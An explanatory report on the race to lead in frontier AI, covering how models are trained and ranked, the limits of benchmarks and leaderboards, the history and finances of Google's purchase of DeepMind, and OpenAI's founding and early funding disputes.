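# The competition to lead in frontier AI since Google bought DeepMind

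## What it means to lead in frontier AI

Frontier AI consists of *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. These models write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A *frontier developer*, or lab, is an organisation that trains them. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, and became the strongest AI research organisation in the world. Rivals then appeared, several in response to the purchase, and first place has been unstable since. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the undisputed best model from early 2023 to early 2024. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts twenty models that have held the lead since then, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

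A *capability lead* means having the most capable model by a stated measure on a stated date. Much of the disagreement over who is ahead comes from leaving out the measure or the date.

The developers that matter in December 2026 are these:

- Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini models.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models.
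- xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which now also goes by SpaceXAI, makes Grok.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models and before them made Llama.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (with Kimi) are the leading Chinese labs, and they publish many of their models as *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### How developers build a frontier model

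A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds it text and code broken into short fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because these help it predict. One run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a poor design choice at the start is expensive.

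A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers make it useful through *post-training*. They train it on examples of good answers, then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through this kind of training to improve its reasoning, and that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Over the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent.

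Reinforcement learning needs a result that a computer can check, so it suits mathematics and code. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Models have therefore improved unevenly, which makes them hard to rank.

Models are trained on specialised chips, either GPUs, most of which come from Nvidia, or TPUs, which Google designs. The computing power these chips supply is called *compute*, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers also need compute to test ideas in smaller experiments and to serve their users, and a chip that is serving users is not available for research. Training data comes from the web, books, code archives, paid experts and, increasingly, other AI models. Developers also need researchers to decide what to try and engineers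 to keep a vast cluster of chips working as one machine.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. Researchers find one by training a series of increasingly large models and plotting their prediction errors against the compute used. The points fall close to a smooth curve, on which each doubling of compute cuts the error by about the same proportion.

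Investors and boards have been willing to pay for ever larger training runs in large part because developers can forecast the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 million run leaves a model with an error of 2.00, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a tenth. A $10 million run should then reach 1.80, a $100 million run 1.62 and a $1 billion run about 1.46. The developer can calculate that last figure before buying any chips, whereas ordinary research spending comes with no such forecast.

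The forecast has limits. Returns shrink as spending grows. In the example, the first extra $9 million lowers the error by 0.20, and the last extra $900 million lowers it by 0.16. The curve predicts errors in guessing text, but not which new skills a larger model will have or whether customers will want them. It also describes only one training recipe. Two labs can use the same amount of training compute and end up with models of different quality because one has better data or methods, which is called *developer-specific efficiency*. How much of any lead comes from compute and how much from that efficiency is disputed.

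### Tests and indices

The plainest way to compare models is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark separates models only while its difficulty is close to their ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group builds its own index, expresses this as a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. For ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25 per cent and one with 150 should score 72 per cent, so their scores would clearly separate them. Models at 180 and 200 would both score above 99 per cent, so their ARC-AGI scores could not be used to rank them.

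Index builders get round this by combining many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as drawing on 41 tests. The index estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several tests, so a good result on a hard test counts for more. It also gives a range of uncertainty for each score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead sets its weights by hand. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25 per cent.

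Nothing in the data dictates that coding should be worth a quarter. Take two imaginary models and three tests, first with equal weights, then with half the weight on coding and a quarter on each of the others:

| | Coding | Science | Office work | Equal weights | Half on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65.0 | 63.8 |

B leads in the fourth column and A leads in the fifth, though both columns use the same six test results. A software company would sensibly call A the better model, while a chemistry department would choose B.

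A model can be much stronger in some areas than in others. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* breaks down the Artificial Analysis score of Mistral Large 4, from the French lab Mistral. Its overall score of 26.0 is made up of 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Still, most tests rank models in a broadly similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests, where 1 would mean identical orderings. That is enough to separate good models from mediocre ones, but not to settle the order of three that are nearly level, which is usually what people are arguing about.

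*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can show which model is better but not by how much, since one more point on a test may stand for a trivial gain or an enormous one. Scores can also depend on the graders. In the largest knowledge-work test of the Artificial Analysis index, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and presentation, even though these companies are competitors in the ranking. The firm uses three models as judges to limit favouritism. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly after it upgraded the graders in August 2026, though the rankings stayed largely the same.

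### Blind votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which the gap between two models' ratings corresponds to the share of wins expected for each.

ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the overall board for 23 to 29 November 2026, with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 points, and it led the separate board for building web pages. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten. The 25-point gap between first and eighth is small. Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the Google model to the Anthropic model about 54 times in 100.

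The votes are open to gaming. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Ratings depend partly on luck, so publishing the best of 27 inflates the score considerably. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which helps a developer train models to suit the voters' tastes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such boards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user with a typical question, rather than how a model performs over long and consequential work. That seems right for the overall board, but the criticism is less damaging to the web-page board, where voters can at least see whether the page works.

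### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

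Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but METR had too few long tasks, and it warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. A rival with half or double the central figure therefore could not safely be ranked behind or ahead of it.

In November, METR published an extended set of measurements that includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models could now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Models did less well on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows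 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

Everyday work is messier still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' own records to argue that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He compared these with benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long, but those ratios are shaky because the benchmark horizons are extrapolations and the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. His broader finding that models handle shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks is much safer, because METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than paid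 work.

### Released and unreleased models

Public rankings cover models that the public can use. A developer may finish a model weeks or months before selling access to it, whether to test its safety, because it costs too much to run, or because its own researchers want to use it first. Rankings can also omit released models. METR cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and for a time in 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

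A lab's unreleased models can be much better than its public ones. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that three unreleased models had better test scores than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors). The public rankings that autumn therefore left out Anthropic's best models. They also could not show whether Anthropic was ahead overall, because outsiders had no comparable view of what Google and OpenAI had not released. Unreleased models also change how fast progress appears to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that public models alone could be used to argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump, but that the internal scores ruled this out.

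A lab that delays a release on safety grounds can fall in the rankings behind a rival that releases early, even if neither lab's abilities have changed.

### Capability, price, users and revenue

The best model is not necessarily the best value. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Alibaba's Qwen4 Max by 70 points on Arena's web-page leaderboard, meaning voters would prefer its pages about 60% of the time. But Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens and Alibaba charged $4.50, according to ITHome's list, and many buyers will choose the cheaper model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in practice.

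A company can also lead by having the most users. According to One Useful Thing, ChatGPT became the default AI for many people because GPT-4 was the top model for a year, and that status does not end as soon as another lab tops an index. A company can also gain users through products they already have, as when Google connects Gemini to a business's existing software. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted in October 2026 that none of the four companies had defined what winning would mean.

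Revenue matters to the capability race mainly because it pays for compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and pays for Google's AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic started without such a business and had to get the money for each new model from investors, partners or customers.

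## Google buys DeepMind, 2013 to 2014

In 2013 DeepMind's research was expensive and it had nothing to sell, a problem that OpenAI and Anthropic would face later. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in November 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, he spent a year trying to get invited to a futurist conference in California because he wanted one minute with its funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

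DeepMind's best evidence that its approach was promising was a program that played Atari video games. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules. A neural network estimated how many points would follow from each possible joystick move, and after each stretch of play, training corrected those estimates towards what had actually happened. In a 2013 paper, DeepMind's researchers tested the method on seven games. It played Pong, Breakout and Enduro better than people did and beat earlier programs at three others. IBM had built its computer Deep Blue only for chess, whereas DeepMind's program could learn several games without being altered. The program was still brittle. Hodson notes that the Breakout player would have failed if its paddle had been moved even slightly up the screen.

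### The bidding

The fullest account of the sale is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which The Wall Street Journal excerpted. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, had spent some 15 years building the company. He argued that Hassabis could perhaps build one as large, but that doing so would take up much of his career, and that if he really wanted AGI, he would get there sooner with the money and computers Google already had.

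This was a good argument partly because DeepMind, according to Hodson, had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Page was offering to spare Hassabis that detour. Page also had a long-standing interest in AI. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his career Page said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because he doubted that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cared more about AI than about other new technologies. DeepMind might need decades of funding, so it needed an owner whose interest would last. In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had pioneered neural networks for recognising images, to build its own AI lab. Facebook then had less need of DeepMind, which presumably weakened the founders' bargaining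 position with Google. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, also wanted to stop Google from buying it, and his reaction to the sale helped lead to the creation of OpenAI.

Before signing, Google had Jeff Dean look at DeepMind's code. Dean had designed much of the software that runs Google's data centres and was a leader of Google Brain, the company's existing AI lab. The Atari paper showed that the method worked, but not whether DeepMind's small team wrote software that a much larger organisation could use. Dean was satisfied with what he saw.

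DeepMind's accounts for 2013 record that three directors, including the early investor Jaan Tallinn, resigned on 24 January 2014. On 27 January a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase but declined to give a price, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).

### Pricing a company with no product

Buyers normally value a company by its profits or sales. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported that DeepMind had around 50 employees and had not yet released a commercial product. According to Mallaby, Google instead based its valuation on DeepMind's scientists, estimating that 30 to 40 of them were worth about $10 million each, or $300 million to $400 million in total. DeepMind was asking for roughly twice as much.

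Ten million dollars a person was less than Google had reportedly paid in 2013 for DNNresearch, a company that consisted of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. That deal was worth a reported $44 million, or nearly $15 million each. Such prices make sense only if the scientists stay, so Google deferred part of the payment for DeepMind. Hodson found that five years after the sale, the founders and early employees were only just nearing the date when they could leave with their money. A source close to the company told him that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two more years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million.

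Google never announced the total price, and published figures differ by more than half. The price is given in pounds in two later reports on DeepMind's accounts, BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion dollar debt and loses $572 million* and BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). The last column shows each figure divided by 35 scientists, the midpoint of the range Google gave.

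| Reported price | Who reported it | Per scientist |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million to $500 million | AFP and Kopytoff, early 2014 | $11 million to $14 million |
| Over $500 million | Other press reports, January 2014 | Over $14 million |
| $600 million | Hodson, 2019 | $17 million |
| £400 million (about $660 million) | BNN Bloomberg and BusinessLIVE | $19 million |
| $650 million | Later histories | $19 million |

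Part of the disagreement is only a matter of currency. A pound was worth about $1.65 in January 2014, so the fourth and fifth rows are almost certainly the same price. The earliest reports of "400 million" may even have dropped a pound sign, though that is a guess. The higher figures look more likely, since the later accounts cluster around them. At those figures DeepMind's founders got most of what they asked for, whereas at $400 million Google paid only its own valuation.

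### London, weapons and the ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms as well as price. He wanted DeepMind to stay in London and run itself. Google also promised the founders not to use their technology for military purposes, and the two sides agreed on who would control AGI if DeepMind ever built it.

The promise about London lasted longest, at least on paper. DeepMind still has its headquarters there, and in the summer of 2026 it moved into a new Google building at King's Cross. But in an August 2026 article titled *Google*, the Greek site Insider.gr, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google was moving control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley as Hassabis gave up the job of chief executive for a new role. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of developing the Gemini models, had moved to California the year before.

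The military promise was private, so outsiders can judge it only by Google's public policy. In 2018 Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, leaving no public commitment to support whatever the founders had obtained in 2014.

To meet the third condition, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. Hodson revealed it in 2019. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One of his sources said that all three founders sat on the board, but the companies would not name its members. Another source regarded the agreement as solid legal protection.

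Even on the kindest reading, the board's powers had a gap, because they covered a technology nobody had built and the agreement offered no obvious protection for what DeepMind was actually making. DeepMind's health division was an example. Suleyman had set it up in 2016 to sell hospitals an app that would warn doctors when a patient was deteriorating, and he had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and within days news came that it would absorb DeepMind's. Google made that decision, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data in other products.

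### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Analysts in 2014 expected DeepMind to improve Google's search results and advertisements, and perhaps its photo tagging and voice recognition. DeepMind's first famous result under Google was a program that played the board game Go.

Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The first learned which moves a strong player would consider by training on about 30 million moves from recorded games, and then improved by playing against itself. The second learned from those practice games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, the program explored only the moves that the first network rated as promising and used the second to evaluate the positions they led to. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat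 Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Hodson puts the audience at 280 million and notes that the victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted.

AlphaGo ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google then used only internally, so an independent DeepMind could not have bought them. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, beat an earlier version of AlphaGo in all 100 games, and needed only four TPUs to play.

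AlphaFold took longer and mattered more outside computing. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow. In 2016 DeepMind began work on predicting the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. Every two years biologists hold a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold won in 2018 with the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, and in 2020 its accuracy was comparable to that of laboratory methods. In 2022 DeepMind announced that it would release more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every known protein. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

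Google got much less out of DeepMind commercially, at least at first. DeepMind announced in 2016 that its algorithms had cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40 per cent, but insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated and that Google had used algorithms for this before DeepMind existed. The purchase did keep DeepMind's researchers away from Facebook and Apple, and it gave Google deep experience of reinforcement learning years before developers began using that method to train language models to reason.

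### What DeepMind cost

DeepMind files accounts with the British company register, so its finances are better documented than those of most corporate labs. BNN Bloomberg reported that it lost £302 million in 2017, though Hodson gives £282 million. It lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Using the higher figure for 2017, its losses over the three years total about £1.25 billion, roughly three times the reported purchase price.

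Most of the money went on people. The Standard reported in *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* that staff and related costs came to £468 million in 2019, an average of about £468,000 for each of roughly 1,000 employees. It also reported that leading researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because other technology companies wanted to hire them. DeepMind covered its losses by borrowing from its owner. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million borrowed this way. In 2019 another Google company waived repayment of £1.1 billion.

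Then the losses stopped. DeepMind (2021) reported a profit of £44 million for 2020. It had not found customers. Its turnover consists of payments from other companies in the group for research, and Google had begun to pay more than the research cost. The years on either side of the change, from DeepMind's accounts for 2019, DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) and its successor for 2024, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, are as follows, in millions of pounds:

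| Year | Paid by other group companies | Administrative costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

From 2021 onwards, the payments exceed the costs by 7 to 19 per cent each year, which suggests that DeepMind charges its owner its costs plus a margin. Google set both the early losses and the later profits, so they are weak evidence of whether DeepMind was a good investment. The accounts are also a poor guide to Google's total spending on AI. DeepMind's costs fell by £277 million in 2024 because other group companies charged it less, while Google was spending more on AI than ever.

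### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted more separation from Google than they had obtained in 2014, and they spent years negotiating for it. One idea was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and quoted DeepMind as proud to have kept "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

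Judging by the accounts, the founders had so little to bargain with because Google funded DeepMind and had just written off its debts. In October 2019 DeepMind's intellectual property moved to another company in the group. Companies often make such transfers for tax reasons, so this one does not prove that Google had overridden the 2014 agreement, but it left the London company with less to take away if it ever separated. By 2020 the company had two directors, neither of them a founder. By 2022 other Alphabet companies employed its entire workforce. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed to rehire its staff, buy back or license its inventions and find someone else to pay more than £1 billion a year.

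The founders had some leverage. Hodson thought Hassabis's strongest advantage was the loyalty of his staff, because many of them felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and they could leave. Page, the closest thing he had to a boss, also protected him. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, the same month Suleyman announced he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

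### Two labs in one company

After 2014 Google owned two of the world's strongest AI labs and ran them separately. Google Brain, founded in 2011, was mostly in California, and its work was closely tied to Google's products. Dean was its best-known leader. DeepMind, led by Hassabis in London, worked mainly on games and science. Google DeepMind credits Brain with the image generator Imagen, a speech model that understands many languages, and a system that lets a language model direct a robot.

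DeepMind and Google Brain both depended on Google's data centres and chips. A TPU training a game-playing program for DeepMind could not also train a translation model for Brain. Google has not published how it divided the chips, but they were not free to DeepMind. According to its accounts, technical infrastructure was one of the main reasons its costs rose by £149 million in 2019.

Keeping Brain and DeepMind separate let Brain work on things that Google's products needed, while DeepMind could spend years on proteins without having to justify it to an advertising business. Researchers who disagreed about how to reach AGI could also try both approaches. But the separation split Google's best people and its chips between two sets of priorities, and neither lab had the authority to commit the whole company to one large project.

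DeepMind's research preferences made this worse. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about Mallaby's biography, highlights his evidence that Hassabis valued science above engineering. He and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws and fell behind. That criticism seems fair for language models, where the size of the training run mattered a great deal. It is less fair to the lab's record as a whole, because AlphaFold came out of the same preference for hard scientific problems.

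Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2024, the merger had no impact on the company's operations. This was probably true, because the legal entity employed nobody and sold research only to its owner.

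## OpenAI turns from a charity into a company, 2015 to 2026

Elon Musk had failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after the sale, he received an email from Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups in return for shares. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He wanted to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and have a non-profit hold their technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. In December 2015 they announced OpenAI, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco. Their main partners were Greg Brockman, formerly the technical head of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had joined Google with Geoffrey Hinton in 2013.

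These emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Some came out as court exhibits and others on OpenAI's website, so the selection reflects what each side wanted to prove. Parts of several messages are still redacted. Even so, the emails are better evidence than the founders' memories ten years later.

Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Larry Page. By his account, he asked what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit. Emails from the time also show a fear of Google, though they focus more on DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and the other founders later reminded him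 of his worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

OpenAI's 2015 charter, quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, promised open-source technology and ruled out private gain. But the founders were less settled on the non-profit form. Three weeks before the launch, Musk had written to Altman, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

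### The pledge of $1 billion

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

OpenAI received about an eighth of the money. In its March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million, but on the witness stand he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Only the $38 million is consistent with OpenAI's figure. Altman had asked Musk for more, $20 million a year for three years,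 in a February 2016 email that the document archive Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits.

Musk argued that he had also given his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. He has a point about recruitment. He testified that he won Sutskever over while Google's founders were trying to keep him, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. On launch day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000.

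Donations could more or less cover OpenAI's salaries, but they could not buy enough computers. In early 2016 OpenAI offered new recruits about $300,000 a year in salary and bonus, and by July 2017 it had 55 people. At that rate, $135 million in donations would have paid them for about eight years.

### From ideas to clusters

In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could yet build AI "because we lack key ideas", and that strong people produce such ideas. He thought massive clusters of chips were "very worth getting" but played "a less important role".

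Sixteen months later he had reversed the order. He explained why in emails of June and July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. A lab can use a cluster to run many small experiments side by side or one big experiment quickly. Sutskever reckoned that 95 per cent of progress came from the big, quick ones. Until recently, though, extra chips had helped little with those, because researchers did not know how to divide a single training run among many machines without wasting most of the added power. A rich company could run more experiments than a university, but not much bigger ones.

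Then engineers learned to split the work across many processors. Facebook showed that it could train an image-recognition model almost 256 times as fast on 256 GPUs as on one. Sutskever wrote that a lab could now combine hundreds of GPUs with hundreds of ordinary processors to run an experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could run in about the same time. The smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

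He also claimed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose patience and focus if a run lasts longer, and they use a bigger model if it is shorter. So the number of chips sets the size of the largest useful experiment. Ten days on OpenAI's 600 GPUs is 6,000 GPU-days, and ten days on 5,000 GPUs is 50,000. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, enough for a million GPU-days if Google used them all for one run.

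He estimated that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs. He believed DeepMind gave each researcher 50 and had rented another 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. These were an outsider's estimates, though he had left Google only a year and a half earlier.

Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He expected them to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. The purchase price works out at roughly $2,700 for each extra chip. At that price, Google Brain's supposed 100,000 would have cost about $270 million, twice everything OpenAI's non-profit ever raised. The spending would have to grow exponentially every year, although he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI in the end.

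Several of his other forecasts in that email were badly wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" and chatbots to be convincing within three years, but ChatGPT came out more than five years later. He still thought some ideas were missing, and listed several, but he now believed that researchers with fast enough computers would find them, much as physicists would make discoveries with a big enough particle accelerator.

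A program that played Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five fight over a map, convinced the others. It learned by playing against itself, and even experiments on a simplified one-against-one game each used more than 1,000 processor cores. On 11 August 2017 it beat the world's best players at the simplified game. Musk emailed that evening, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

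### Who would control the company

By then the founders agreed that donors would not pay for what Sutskever wanted. In July Brockman had proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and eventually a government project. He and Sutskever were also interested in Cerebras, a start-up designing very large AI chips, because exclusive access to its chips might put OpenAI ahead of Google.

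They spent the next six weeks arguing about control. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined. Both accounts fit the plan he emailed to Sutskever on 13 September 2017. Musk would appoint four of the seven directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, which would cut his share of the votes to a third or a quarter.

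The catch was that each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing members, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could therefore have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked, though he may never have meant to use that power.

Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which they had founded OpenAI to keep Hassabis from having. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of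 LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime.

Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit, but privately he saw a definite path to only tens of millions of dollars in donations. That winter the founders considered selling a digital currency to the public. They dropped the idea after members of OpenAI's safety team raised concerns and Musk objected that he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

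On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, had just sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed Google far ahead with 83. Karpathy argued that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and fund itself with profits from self-driving cars. He noted that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing, and that Alphabet could easily afford this from its profit of about $20 billion. Musk agreed, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla.

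Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was right about the amount but wrong to think that only Tesla could supply it.

### Capped profits and Microsoft's first billion

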